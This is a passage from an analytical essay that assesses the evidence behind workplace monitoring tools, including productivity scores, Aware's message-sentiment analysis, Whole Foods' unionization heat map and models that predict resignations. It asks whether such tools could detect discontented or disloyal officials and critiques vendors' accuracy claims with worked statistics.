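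This fits the meta-analyses better than it first appears to. They classify studies by the purpose of the monitoring and find no clear pattern for performance. Monitoring without a stated purpose has a slightly negative correlation with performance in Ravid and colleagues' preliminary figures and a slightly positive one in Siegel and colleagues', and both intervals include zero. Kala and Lyons varied whether workers could see that a decision about them followed from what they had done. This is more specific than a stated purpose, because workers could be told the general purpose of monitoring and still not see that connection.

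Some studies find that monitoring helps. In a field experiment in Kenya, Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, made the activity of the people monitoring remote workers more visible to those workers, without changing the pay or the technology. The workers performed better on parts of the task they weren't directly paid for. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, found a positive relationship between monitoring and performance in a survey of 223 employees in China, but a survey can't easily rule out that better-run firms both monitor more and get more from their staff.

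Such gains may fade. König told Scientific American that workers briefly improve and then return to their routines. His review cites growing evidence that even body cameras do not significantly change police behaviour over the long term. This is one of the few results about people who carry weapons for the state, and it gives little reason to expect that monitoring alone will control their behaviour.

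Monitoring may work better when it targets a single, well-defined act. Siegel and colleagues excluded studies of hand-washing in hospitals for this reason, so we can learn little about such cases from their average. Scientific American describes an Australian mining company that used headbands to track brainwaves and reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. It also describes a 2020 study of truck drivers, in which those monitored electronically were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours, which the monitoring recorded, but more likely to crash.

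### How a score can rise while output falls

Monitoring software can measure only the work it records. A caseworker who reads a paper file, visits an applicant or thinks about a hard decision produces no keystrokes, and many scores would count that time as idle. Staff who know this have a reason to do less of this work, even if they don't want to cheat.

The table gives an invented example. A caseworker decides permit applications, and the software awards one point for each hour in the case system, half a point for each hour of email and nothing for anything else. The norm is 5 points a day, which gives a score of 100.

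| | Before she learns of the score | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the case system | 3 | 3.5 |
| Hours of email | 1 | 2.5 |
| Hours reading paper files and phoning applicants | 4 | 2 |
| Points | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Score | 70 | 95 |
| Correct decisions per day | 10 | 8 |

Her score rises by more than a third while her output falls by a fifth. She has worked the same eight hours, and nothing in the log is false. If the norm is the team's average and her colleagues respond in the same way, the norm will rise too. At a norm of 6 points, a colleague who kept to the old routine would see their score drop from 70 to 58 and would appear to be the one underperforming.

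Researchers should test a productivity score on data from after the employer has begun to act on it. In records from before staff knew about the score, researchers may find a fairly good correlation with output that then weakens once people start working to raise their scores.

Other staff do cheat. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working, according to its disclosures to the body that oversees US brokers. Such cases show that some people will fake activity even when their jobs are at stake, but not how common this is, because successful fakers would not appear in any disclosure. An employer that discovers faking may respond with stricter tracking, which can lead to better fakes without giving the employer any more information about output.

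### What a score reveals about an official's obedience

Suppose a government orders its tax inspectors to audit the donors of an opposition party. If an inspector never opened the files, software could flag his inactivity within days, but a manager could also catch him by noticing that the audits were late.

An inspector who opposes the order but wants to keep his job would probably do something less obvious, such as asking for a legal opinion, requesting documents he doesn't need, and writing long emails about the obstacles. All of this counts as activity, and under the scoring rule in the example, two hours of obstructive email would earn him a full point. A willing colleague who spent ten minutes approving an audit in the case system would earn a sixth of a point, so a ruler who relied on the score would reward the inspector who obstructed the order over the colleague who carried it out.

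Low scores are not much more informative. An official may score badly because he is ill, poorly trained or busy with work that the software doesn't record. If only a few officials are resisting orders, most low scores will have causes like these.

Governments can instead count results, such as audits completed or permits revoked, and this may work well for routine orders. Counting forces a reluctant official to produce something, but he can often choose what. For instance, he can audit the donors whose accounts are most likely to be in order. Like the truck drivers who kept to their hours, he then meets the requirement being measured without necessarily achieving its purpose.

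To tell whether an official was carrying out an order in earnest, someone would have to read his decisions and compare them with what a willing official would have done with the same files. A language model might be able to do this, but a test of productivity scores provides almost no evidence on whether it can. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues pooled date from 2009 or earlier, long before software could follow the reasoning in a document. A more informative workplace test would have a model grade finished work that required judgement, such as insurance decisions or legal memos, and compare its grades with those of experts who had not seen the model's grades. Some of the work should come from people the researchers had asked to do the job badly without making it obvious.

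## Checking tools that flag discontent or predict union organizing

Sentiment tools label each message as positive, negative or neutral. This is closer to a search for disaffected officials than a productivity score, which shows that someone was typing but not what they wrote. Sentiment tools are also harder to check. An employer can count a clerk's correct entries, but the only standard for the tone of a message is how people read it, and people often disagree.

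### From a message to a named person

Aware sells software that analyses messages on Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar platforms. HR Grapevine's *Starbucks, Walmart, & AstraZeneca all using AI to monitor employee messaging* (2024), which draws on a CNBC report, also names Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile and Nestlé as customers. It lists uses such as tracking staff sentiment in real time, spotting harassment and gauging reactions to new HR policies. Aware also sells archiving and legal search, so a company could be a customer without looking at sentiment scores.

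If an employee posts "Great, another reorganisation" in a Teams channel, Aware's software receives a copy through Teams' connection for outside programs. According to an Aware brochure, the software collects private chats as well as channel messages, and records whether the author later edits or deletes them. It then labels the message for language, sentiment and toxic speech. A model that relied on the word "Great" would label this sarcastic message as positive.

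Next, the software combines the labels into reports. Managers can split these by department or length of service, and TechSpot mentions tags for job role, age and gender. The reports leave out names, but if a team has only one woman over fifty, a chart for women over fifty on that team describes only her.

A separate search tool can identify people directly. In a datasheet listed on the UK government's marketplace for public-sector buyers, Mimecast (2024) explains that investigators can filter messages by negative sentiment and by user, then read the whole conversation. The archive holds the names, so the anonymity of the reports depends on whom the employer allows to use this tool.

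It is less clear how much of the conversation the sentiment reports cover. Mimecast's *Slack Sentiment Analysis* says they draw on public channels, whereas the Teams brochure lists sentiment among the labels for private chats. According to a risk report by Aware, over 90% of messages are in private or restricted channels, so a tool limited to public channels would miss most of what staff write, probably including their franker complaints.

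Press reports disagree about how many messages Aware has processed. The Peak's *AI may be spying on your work chats* gives 6.5 billion, while FOX 7 Austin's *These major companies are using AI to snoop through employees' messages* gives up to 20 billion, both from more than three million employees. Aware's risk report analysed 6.6 billion messages, so the smaller figure may describe one study and the larger one the whole archive. Both figures are plausible, since at the report's rate of about 9,000 messages per employee per year, three million people would write 6.5 billion in three months and 20 billion in nine.

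Mimecast, an email security company, bought Aware in August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mimecast acquires Aware to enhance security and compliance in workplace collaboration tools* (2024). In Mimecast's announcement, Aware's chief executive stressed its ability to "surface real-time insider threats at scale". Looking for insider threats is closer to loyalty surveillance than measuring morale is.

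### The claim to match a "human benchmark"

Aware's brochure says that its sentiment model "matches the human benchmark" on workplace messages. Its risk report says the model labelled 85.8% of 12,573 messages correctly, compared with about 60% for models from Google and Microsoft. Mimecast reports that, according to Aware's data scientists, people disagree about the sentiment of roughly 15% of messages. The brochure's claim seems to rest on the model's accuracy being close to the 85% rate at which people agree.

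But one of these percentages measures how often the model matched the label that the testers treated as correct, and the other measures how often two people chose the same label. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each person independently picks the right one 92% of the time. Two people will then agree on about 85% of messages (0.92² + 0.08²). A tool that is right 86% of the time would appear to be as accurate as the people, although it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as either of them.

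Academic studies make the same comparison. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) reports that GPT-5's labels for tweets about markets matched the majority label from three people at a rate of 0.80, while the people matched each other at 0.67 to 0.71. The paper calls this near-human reliability. If these rates are simple shares of tweets, each person must have matched the majority about 85% of the time, more often than GPT-5 did. Part of that advantage comes from each person's own vote counting toward the majority. A fairer test would compare both the model and one person with the majority of the other people.

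Aware's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its report says that 1 in 71 messages is negative and 1 in 28 positive, so about 95% are neutral. A program that labelled every message neutral would be right 95% of the time, well above the model's 85.8%. If the test messages had the same mix, misread positive and negative messages could account for at most 5 points of the model's 14.2% error rate, and at least 9 points would have to come from neutral messages that it labelled positive or negative. At most about a quarter of its positive and negative labels would then be right. Alternatively, the test set may have contained far more positive and negative messages than usual, in which case an employer should not expect 85.8% accuracy in practice.

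Trends in such data need similar caution. Aware reports that the share of negative messages rose from 0.3% in 2018 to 1.4%, and interprets this as worsening behaviour. But a change in its detection models or customers could also have produced the rise. Aware attributes part of a fall in shared passwords to better detection models.

In 2023 Aware compared its model with Llama-2-13b, a small language model from Meta. CIO Influence's *Aware's AI Data Platform Dominates in Head-to-Head Showdown Against Meta's Llama-2* reports that Aware's model scored 87.3% and Llama-2-13b scored 62.7%. Language models have improved so much since then that this comparison is a poor guide to what an employer could use today.

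### What a convincing test would require

To accept the claim about a human benchmark, a buyer would need a test along these lines, preferably by someone other than the vendor:

1. Draw messages at random from an employer whose data the vendor has never used for training.
2. Ask at least three people who know the workplace's jargon to label each message, without seeing the model's answer or each other's.
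3. Report how often the labellers agree, and how often they would agree by chance.
4. Report recall and precision for negative messages separately, at the rate at which such messages really occur.
5. Score one labeller against the others in the same way as the model.
6. Repeat the analysis for each dialect and language that staff use.

The sample has to be large. If 1 in 71 messages is negative, 5,000 random messages will contain only about 70 negative ones, so an estimated recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

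The first step matters because accuracy transfers badly between groups of people, even when they do similar work. In *Towards Trustworthy Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering*, Obaidi, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) tested older tools on ten sets of developers' messages. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score. The best tool overall scored 0.94 on one set of messages from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and 0.58 on another. The labels can also be unreliable. Obaidi and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with the official labels as little as 62.5% of the time.

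Dialect can bias both the labellers and the model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a study in which labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. It also describes older models that labelled tweets in that dialect offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Newer models still have the problem. All 19 language models in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) rated text in African American English as angrier and less professional, and 18 rated its speakers as more toxic, by an average of about nine percentage points. Many of the individual shifts were too small to be statistically significant, but so many models would rarely shift in the same direction by chance.

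A tool can also miss meaning conveyed through dialect. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that Nigerians may signal sarcasm by switching from standard English to Pidgin, which tests built only from English text don't capture. Aware offers sentiment analysis for Slack only in English and Spanish, and claims 86% accuracy for the Spanish model. A multilingual civil service would need evidence of accuracy for each of its languages.

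### How well language models read workplace messages

Researchers often test emotion detection on software developers' messages because many of them are public. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (2026), a review, describes a study in which early language models were worse at detecting developers' emotions than smaller, specially trained models. More recent results are better but uneven.

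In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) ran a 120-billion-parameter model on 898 GitHub conversations. People had judged 202 of them toxic, using a broad definition that includes dismissive and mocking remarks. The model flagged none of the other 696 (100% precision), but it found only 101 of the toxic ones (50% recall).

The researchers also examined the mistakes of a smaller model, which was right about 90% of the time. Rising tension and subtle criticism were the best predictors of its errors, while open hostility was easy for it to judge. The model's stated confidence identified only 14% of the errors, even at the best setting, and its disagreements with a second model identified just 5%. An employer therefore can't assume that either check will reveal which complaints the model has misread.

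How researchers frame the question can matter a lot. In *Toxicity Ahead* (2025), a language model summarised how a GitHub conversation was developing, then forecast whether it would turn toxic, with an F1 of 0.901. Forecasting is closer to early warning than labelling finished conversations is, and the result suggests that a model may do much better with the whole exchange than with single messages.

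*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 cheap models on short posts about academic research. Some posts were sarcastic, praising a study to mock it, for instance by calling a result "robust" when it depended on a single participant. The best models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of all posts. On a balanced set of 500, average recall was above 90% for sincere praise and sincere criticism but only 52% for sarcasm. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary computer, detected 4% of the sarcasm in a harder set.

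The top scores probably exaggerate how well those models would read real messages. Two language models wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those on which three leading models agreed, so the test excluded any post that would have confused all the leading models. On three standard sets of sarcastic and sincere online text, *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) measured an average accuracy of 73% for GPT-4.1-mini. That is an older, small model, and such tests often leave out context that would help anyone recognise a joke, whereas an employer's system could look up the author's earlier messages.

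Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Labelling 50,000 posts with Haman's ten best models cost between $1.18 and $5.10, depending on the model. At those prices, labelling the 90 million messages that Aware expects from 10,000 employees in a year would cost roughly $2,000 to $9,000, if the messages were no longer than Haman's posts.

### Negative messages, discontented people and disloyal people

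Even a perfectly accurate sentiment label is not, by itself, evidence of disloyalty. An official might write to her department head, "This rule will leave disabled claimants without money for a month. I think it's a serious mistake." A tool should label this message negative, but she may have written it because she cares whether the department does its job. A colleague who has stopped caring might only ever write "Thanks, will do," which a tool would not label negative.

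Mimecast's *Understand both sentiment and toxicity of Slack messages* notes that productive messages can be negative but healthy, which is a reason to score toxicity separately from sentiment. Toxicity scores may identify rude people, but they could miss someone planning to leak documents, who has good reason to be polite.

Negative messages are also too common for one to identify a discontented employee. Aware estimates that 10,000 employees write 1.1 million of them a year, or about two per person per week. To identify discontented employees, an employer would have to look for a pattern across many messages and check it against another source, such as an anonymous survey. That comparison is feasible for whole teams but much harder for individuals, who may not answer honestly if the employer can link the survey to their names.

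Predicting disloyalty from discontent is harder still. Suppose 300 of 1,000 officials resent their government, and 10 of those 300 would leak documents to harm it. A perfect detector of resentment would flag all 300, but only about 3% of them would be leakers, a lift of 3.3 over the 1% base rate. A tool that reads messages would probably do worse, since the ten have the strongest reason to sound content. If they hid their feelings much better than their colleagues, people with negative messages could even be less likely than average to be leakers.

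Mimecast's *Microsoft Teams Sentiment Analysis* advertises that sentiment analysis can reveal potential insider threats and even plans for sabotage. The accuracy figures for sentiment do not support this, because they come from a test of tone. The same page describes a drug company that used Aware after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to follow what its Russian, Ukrainian and other staff were saying about the war. Its stated aims were to support staff, stop rumours and keep conversations professional. A government could use the same method to find out who opposed a war, but this would identify opinions, as in the reported search for anti-Trump language among US federal workers.

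### How small errors reach almost everyone

A low error rate per message can produce a very high error rate per person. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and an organisation has 1,000 staff, none of them disaffected, who each send 300 messages. This takes less than eleven days at 28 messages a day, the average that Aware reports for large companies. If the tool's errors are independent, each person has about a 0.2% chance (0.98 to the 300th power) of avoiding a false flag, so the tool would wrongly flag about 998 of the 1,000.

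Ignoring people with only a few flags works less well than it would if errors were independent. The average person has six flags, and with independent errors only about 19 of the 1,000 would have twelve or more. But a model that misreads one of somebody's dry jokes will probably misread the next one too. Someone who handles complaints will quote angry customers every day, and if a model tends to misjudge a dialect, that will affect its results for everything a speaker of that dialect writes.

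Suppose the tool wrongly flags 11% of messages from 100 staff members and 1% from the other 900. The overall rate is still 2%, and the tool produces the same 6,000 false flags on average.

| Staff wrongly flagged, out of 1,000 | Same 2% error rate for everyone | 11% for 100 people, 1% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 998 | 956 |
| At least twelve flags | 19 | 100 |

With the stricter rule, the tool flags nearly all of the 100 people it misreads and almost nobody else. An investigator would see a small group with about 33 flags each and might take the repetition as confirmation, although the flags share a single cause. More messages would make this worse by separating the misread group even more clearly from everyone else.

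People who write a lot also get more false flags. Aware found that the top 20% of authors write over 67% of messages, which is about eight times as many per person as their colleagues write. If people average 28 messages a day, a 2% error rate would give a typical heavy writer about two false flags a day, and anyone else about one every four days. Dividing each person's flags by the number of messages they sent would correct for message volume, but not for dialect or humour.

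Tests on a few hundred items can't rule out such problems. The large model in the GitHub test made no false positives in 696 conversations, but a tool that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless conversations would get the same result about one time in sixteen. If its errors were independent, that tool would wrongly flag, at least once, about 70% of people who each took part in 300 harmless conversations. A useful test should therefore follow the same people over many messages and report how many of them are wrongly flagged.

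### Predicting where workers will unionize

An employer that fears collective action may care more about where unhappy workers are likely to organize than about who is unhappy. In April 2020 Business Insider revealed that Whole Foods, the American grocery chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores on this likelihood. Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* says the map covered all 510 stores and used more than two dozen measures. The Verge's *Whole Foods is Reportedly Using a Heat Map to Track Stores* (2020) lists three groups of measures: "external risks", "store risks" and "team member sentiment".

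Most of the known inputs describe a store and its surroundings, such as staff turnover, calls to human resources, the distance to a union office, and local unemployment and poverty. According to The Daily Dot, the map rated stores as riskier if they had lower pay, higher sales, more compensation claims or less racial diversity. A government could similarly rate army units or ministries by pay, grievances and location without reading anyone's messages, and then post trusted officers to the riskiest ones.

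Gizmodo quotes an internal document as saying that early identification allowed the company to send resources to "the highest need locations". Inverse's *Whole Foods is tracking which stores are most likely to unionize* quotes the same words as a company statement and adds that the stated goal was to address challenges "before they become problematic". Gizmodo reported that Amazon had not commented on the map's existence.

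These accounts describe what went into the scores, but checking their accuracy would require comparing them with later events. In the US, a researcher could do this with public case records from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that workers or their union usually petition when they want a union election. Each petition has a date and names a workplace, so a researcher with a dated copy of the scores could check whether later petitions came from the high-risk stores.

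Suppose 5 of the 510 stores petitioned over the next few years. If 3 of them were among the 51 stores with the highest scores, recall would be 60% and precision about 6%, for a lift of six. Random scores would do this well less than 1% of the time. If only 2 of the 5 were among those 51, the lift would be four, but random scores would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Because one petition more or less could change the conclusion, a convincing test would need several employers or a long period.

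A bigger problem is that Whole Foods made the map to act on it. If a manager raised pay at a high-risk store and the workers then lost interest in a union, a correct warning would look like a false alarm. Researchers would need to know which stores received extra attention, and would ideally use scores from before anyone acted on them. Petitions also miss campaigns that never gain enough support, since a union usually needs backing from at least 30% of the workers concerned to file one. Accusations of labour-law violations would be a poor additional outcome to test against because the map already used them as an input, so the test would partly measure how well past accusations predict further ones.

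Researchers could start without any employer's scores and try to predict union petitions from public information, such as local unemployment, union membership and the distance to a union office. If an employer later let them add sentiment scores for each workplace, they could measure how much reading the messages helped by counting how many more petitions they caught with the same number of flags.

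## Checking predictions of who will resign

Resignation is the easiest target behaviour to test because it is common and personnel records show who left and when. An employer with 10,000 staff may lose hundreds of them to resignation every year, and with 500 leavers a researcher can measure a tool's recall to within about four percentage points. By contrast, nobody records the day an employee becomes discontented, and a company may see only a handful of union petitions in several years. Few of the acts that a government fears from its officials are nearly as common as resignation.

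The records still need some interpretation. A model of resignations should leave out dismissals, which have different causes, but someone who quits a week before an expected dismissal will usually count as having resigned. Departure dates can also be vague. In *A Comparison of Modern Machine Learning Methods for Applied Attrition Modeling*, Hess (2025) studied a contact-centre company whose staff often stop turning up without giving notice, so the company can tell that someone left in March only when they don't return in April.

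### How a model learns from past leavers

Employers have traditionally relied on exit interviews and annual surveys. Warwick Business School's *How can firms stop top talent leaving* points out that an exit interview usually comes too late to keep the person, and that an annual survey doesn't show who is thinking about leaving now. A predictive model can update its scores whenever new data comes in, and employers already have much of the data.

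Hewlett-Packard's "Flight Risk" score is an early example. According to INFORMS's *Predictive Analytics* (2013), two of the company's analysts began work in 2011 on a score for each of its roughly 330,000 employees. They collected two years of data on salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations, and recorded whether each person had quit. Software searched this data for combinations of factors typical of leavers. One surprising finding was that promoted employees were less likely to leave in the company as a whole, but more likely to leave in the team that managed salespeople's pay, unless they also got a substantial raise.

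A model can fit past data closely by picking up coincidences, so researchers have to test it on data it has not seen. The most convincing method is to train it on everyone who left up to, say, December, give it only the information available in December, and compare its predictions with who actually leaves by June. A common shortcut is cross-validation, which divides the records from a single period into groups, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every group has been used for testing. This shows whether a pattern holds for other people in the same period, but not whether it will hold during a recession or under a new pay scale.

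### What 95% accuracy could mean

In April 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said the company could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *IBM predicts who's about to quit*, 2019). She also said the system had saved about $300 million by keeping staff (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM's 'predictive attrition program' can identify employees about to quit*). *IBM algorithm predicts worker flight with 95% accuracy* (Donlon, 2019) reports that IBM did not disclose which data it had analysed.

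The accuracy figure can't be interpreted without the base rate. If 5% of staff leave within six months, a tool that flags nobody is 95% accurate, but other tools with the same accuracy could be far more useful. The table shows four possibilities for an organisation with 10,000 staff, 500 of whom leave.

| People flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Leavers missed | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
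|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 95% | 0% | – |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 490 | 95% | 2% | 50% |
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 950 | 475 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 95% | 50% |

All four tools make 500 mistakes. Each leaver a tool catches means one fewer mistake, so its total stays at 500 only if it also wrongly flags someone who stays. Any tool that flags people therefore has a precision of 50%, but its recall can be almost any value.

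The same figure would be more impressive at a higher base rate. If 1,000 of the 10,000 left, a tool that made only 500 mistakes would have to catch at least half of the people who left. IBM might also have meant something other than overall accuracy, such as the share of flagged people who later left. Without the base rate and a definition, we can't tell from Rometty's figure whether the tool is excellent or worthless.

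### Judging a list of the people most likely to leave

Employers often want a manageable list, such as the 10% of staff with the highest scores. Suppose 500 of 10,000 staff will leave, and the list of 1,000 includes 200 of them. Precision is 20%, recall is 40%, and lift is 4. Even a perfect tool could not exceed 50% precision here, because only 500 of the 1,000 people listed could be leavers.

Hewlett-Packard reported its results in a similar form. The 40% of employees with the highest scores included 75% of those who would quit, for a lift of 1.9. A list that includes 40% of the staff can't have a lift above 2.5, so this result isn't directly comparable with the lift of 4. If the score had only two levels, above and below that cut-off, its AUC would be about 0.7.

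### Seven algorithms at one company

For doctoral research at the University of Georgia, Hess compared seven algorithms on the contact-centre company's personnel records for each month from April to October 2023. The inputs included hours worked, earnings, attendance, managers' ratings and satisfaction surveys. Each month's data covered 830 to 1,000 people, and Hess repeated the tests on random samples of 500. On average, about 11% of staff resigned each month. If everyone faced that risk every month, only a quarter of a group would remain after a year, so this workforce was very different from a typical ministry's.

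The table shows averages over all months and sample sizes. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the inputs, and ridge regression, lasso and elastic net are versions of it that keep the weights small. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions, and random forest and XGBoost combine many trees.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 89% | 1% | 5% | 0.30 |
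| Ridge regression | 89% | 2% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Lasso | 89% | 2% | 6% | 0.35 |
| Decision tree | 88% | 3% | 5% | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 6% | 23% | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 87% | 9% | 19% | 0.70 |
| XGBoost | 85% | 21% | 28% | 0.68 |

XGBoost was the least accurate algorithm but found by far the most leavers. The three most accurate algorithms flagged hardly anyone, and a program that flagged nobody would also have been about 89% accurate. An employer who went by accuracy would therefore have chosen one of the worst tools for finding leavers.

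Some of the AUC figures look wrong. An AUC of 0.25 means that the model usually ranked leavers below stayers, so reversing its ranking would give 0.75. Models rarely fail so consistently. Logistic regression's flags were also right about twice as often as random ones, which would be odd if it had ranked people backwards. The scores were most likely reversed when Hess calculated the AUC. If so, ridge regression and logistic regression ranked people slightly better than random forest did, and Hess's conclusion that tree-based methods are superior holds only for the flags.

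Hess also tried different thresholds for XGBoost on 2,025 predictions, 227 of which were about people who left. The table compares two of these thresholds with the other lists.

| List | Share of staff flagged | Recall | Precision | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 40% | 20% | 4.0 | 10 |
| Hess: XGBoost, stricter | 10% | 24% | 26% | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| Hess: XGBoost, looser | 23% | 42% | 21% | 1.9 | 4.4 |
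| Hewlett-Packard | 40% | 75% | not reported | 1.9 | 2.5 |

In the stricter version, 54 of the 204 flagged people left. Precision was higher than in the invented example even though the tool was worse, because leavers were more than twice as common.

At a threshold in between, the model predicted 231 leavers, almost exactly the true number, but only 57 of those people left. The forecast would have helped a manager decide how many replacements to hire, but it was wrong about three quarters of the individuals it flagged. Forecasting a total is much easier than identifying individuals because the people wrongly flagged offset the leavers the model missed. A vendor could show that a tool predicts totals accurately in order to sell it as a way to identify individuals.

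An employer who acted only on the model's most confident predictions would not have gained any reliability. Only 9 of the 52 people to whom the model gave at least a 90% chance of leaving did so, and precision was no better in this group than in the longer lists. The predicted probabilities were too high partly because Hess had added artificial leavers to the training data, which tends to inflate them. This was done to stop the algorithms from ignoring such a small group.

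All these results come from cross-validation within a single month, so they don't show how a model trained in April would have done in October. Hess also chose the inputs partly by how well they correlated with resignations in April, which may have made that month's results look better than they should.

People's behavior predicted resignation better than their survey answers did. Those who worked fewer hours, had poorer attendance or had joined more recently were more likely to leave, with correlations of around −0.2. People who were more satisfied with their pay and managers were, unexpectedly, slightly more likely to leave, but these correlations were only about 0.08. People who completed fewer surveys also left more often, and this predicted resignation better than their answers did. Hess suggests that the algorithms probably identified people who had already decided to quit and had begun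 to withdraw.

### What email adds

Email might reveal sooner than attendance does that someone intends to leave. Gloor, Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting Managerial Turnover through E-Mail Based Social Network Analysis*, examined 18 months of email from 866 managers at a global services company, 111 of whom left. They used records of who wrote to whom to calculate each manager's closeness, which is higher when fewer steps separate a person from everyone else in the network. They also counted how many messages it took to get a reply, and measured the emotion and complexity of the language in subject lines.

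Managers who left had much lower closeness than those who stayed, with a correlation of −0.48. The number of emails a manager sent and the time taken to reply did not distinguish the two groups. Gloor and colleagues report how well each set of measures fits the data, on a scale where 0 is no better than giving everyone the same risk. Closeness alone scored 0.28, message counts and reply times 0.04, and language less than 0.01. They also say that departing managers write more emotionally, but the correlation they report is slightly negative.

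The researchers described managers whose fate they already knew and did not test the model on others. They give no AUC, precision or recall, so their results can't be compared with Hess's.

A second analysis followed the 111 leavers over time. In the fifth and fourth months before departure, they became more central in the network and needed more messages to get a reply. The company required three months' notice, so these changes came before the formal resignation and could in principle serve as a warning. But the rise in centrality made leavers look more like stayers, who had higher closeness on average. A tool would therefore have to compare each manager's behavior with that manager's own past behavior, and its users would need to know how often people who are not leaving show the same change.

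*Enculturation Trajectories* studies the writing style of 601 employees of a technology company, using more than ten million emails from 2009 to 2014. For each person and month, it calculates what share of the words sent and what share of the words received fall into each of 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words. It then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common. A person's "cultural fit" is the negative logarithm of this divergence, so it is higher for people who write more like their correspondents.

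Employees near the bottom of the fit scale had an estimated 46% chance of dismissal within three years, four times that of employees in the middle. But early fit did not predict resignation. People who later resigned began like those who stayed, reached their highest fit about halfway through their time at the company, and then drifted away from their colleagues' style.

That curve is hard to use before someone leaves, because the researchers measured each leaver's time at the company as a fraction of their total stay. In an employee's twelfth month, nobody can know whether she is halfway through a two-year stay or near the start of a ten-year one. An employer could instead look for any sustained drop in fit, but the value of that signal depends on how many people show such a drop and stay.

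Neither study used a language model to read the messages. Both reduced them to counts and simple scores, so current AI might extract considerably more information from the same mailboxes. An employer that still had old email and a list of who had left could test this fairly easily.

### Scores that are too good, and data that cannot settle the matter

A prediction of who will leave can look almost perfect if it uses information from the last days before each departure. *WELD* (2025), a dataset of emotions in a small workplace team, includes 27 people with enough data for a prediction, 14 of whom left. An early test gave an AUC of 0.99, but it used data right up to each departure. With only each person's first 30 active days, the best AUC was 0.79, with a margin of error of about 0.17 either way because the group was so small. An attempt to predict the order in which people would leave scored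 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers suspect that the 0.79 largely reflects who stayed long enough to be in the data, and they advise caution about any AUC close to 1 in this field.

Other results come from simulated data. Hess notes that computer scientists have published more than 50 papers on predicting resignations in 20 years, and lists reliance on such data among their limitations. El-rayes, Smith and Taylor describe one widely available dataset, from IBM, as synthetic in *An Explicative and Predictive Study of Employee Attrition using Tree-based Models*. Whoever creates synthetic data decides, directly or through a program, how employees who leave differ from those who stay. An algorithm that does well on it has found a pattern that was put there, which is a reasonable exercise for students but provides almost no evidence about real employees. The IBM dataset is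 also separate from the system behind Rometty's claim, so high scores on it don't support the 95% figure.

El-rayes and colleagues instead used real data on 5,550 job changes, taken from résumés that people had shared with Glassdoor, a site for reviewing employers. Unlike an ordinary workforce, this sample includes only people who changed jobs. In 74% of cases the person moved to a new employer, and in the rest they changed roles within the same one, so a tool that flagged every case would have a precision of 74%. The inputs also include the change in salary after the move and the difference between the old and new employers' ratings. An employer could not know either in advance, and the ratings difference would often reveal the answer, because it should be zero or small for people who stay with the same employer.

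Public data can still help predict departures. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) describes a deep-learning model that uses public data and accounts for competitors' influence and how departures tend to spread among colleagues. The paper suggests that firms could add private records, such as performance evaluations. Comparing the model's results with and without those records would show how much they improve its predictions.

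### Sangfor and the detection of a job search

Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, developed a tool that looked for more direct evidence. The China Project's *Chinese tech workers outraged by surveillance tool that flags employees* describes a screenshot that showed how often staff visited job sites and how many applications they had sent, with links to download their résumés. The tool also searched emails and chats for phrases such as "no prospects" and "low wage". According to Blue Whale Media, a Chinese business outlet that The China Project cites, Sangfor based the tool on a patent registered in 2018. Across all its products, the company claims more than 100,000 customers, including government agencies.

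The tool became widely known in February 2022 through a post on Maimai, a Chinese professional network. The Star's *China tech firm develops controversial IT system* (2022) reports that the man who wrote the post claimed his company fired him after the monitoring system revealed his job applications. The China Project identifies the employer as Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and says the man's boss claimed to know exactly when he had started thinking about leaving.

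Zhihu said that it had never installed or used the system and could not tell whether the screenshot was authentic, according to Pandaily's *Zhihu Denies Using Behavior Perception System to Monitor Employees* (2022). Sangfor removed the product from its website after a public outcry, although The China Project thinks customers could probably still buy it on request. There is good evidence that the product existed, but the only evidence that Zhihu used it, or that it led to a dismissal, is one anonymous post and a disputed screenshot. At least two years later, Chatham House, a British policy institute, knew of no prominent case of a Chinese firm using AI to fire workers.

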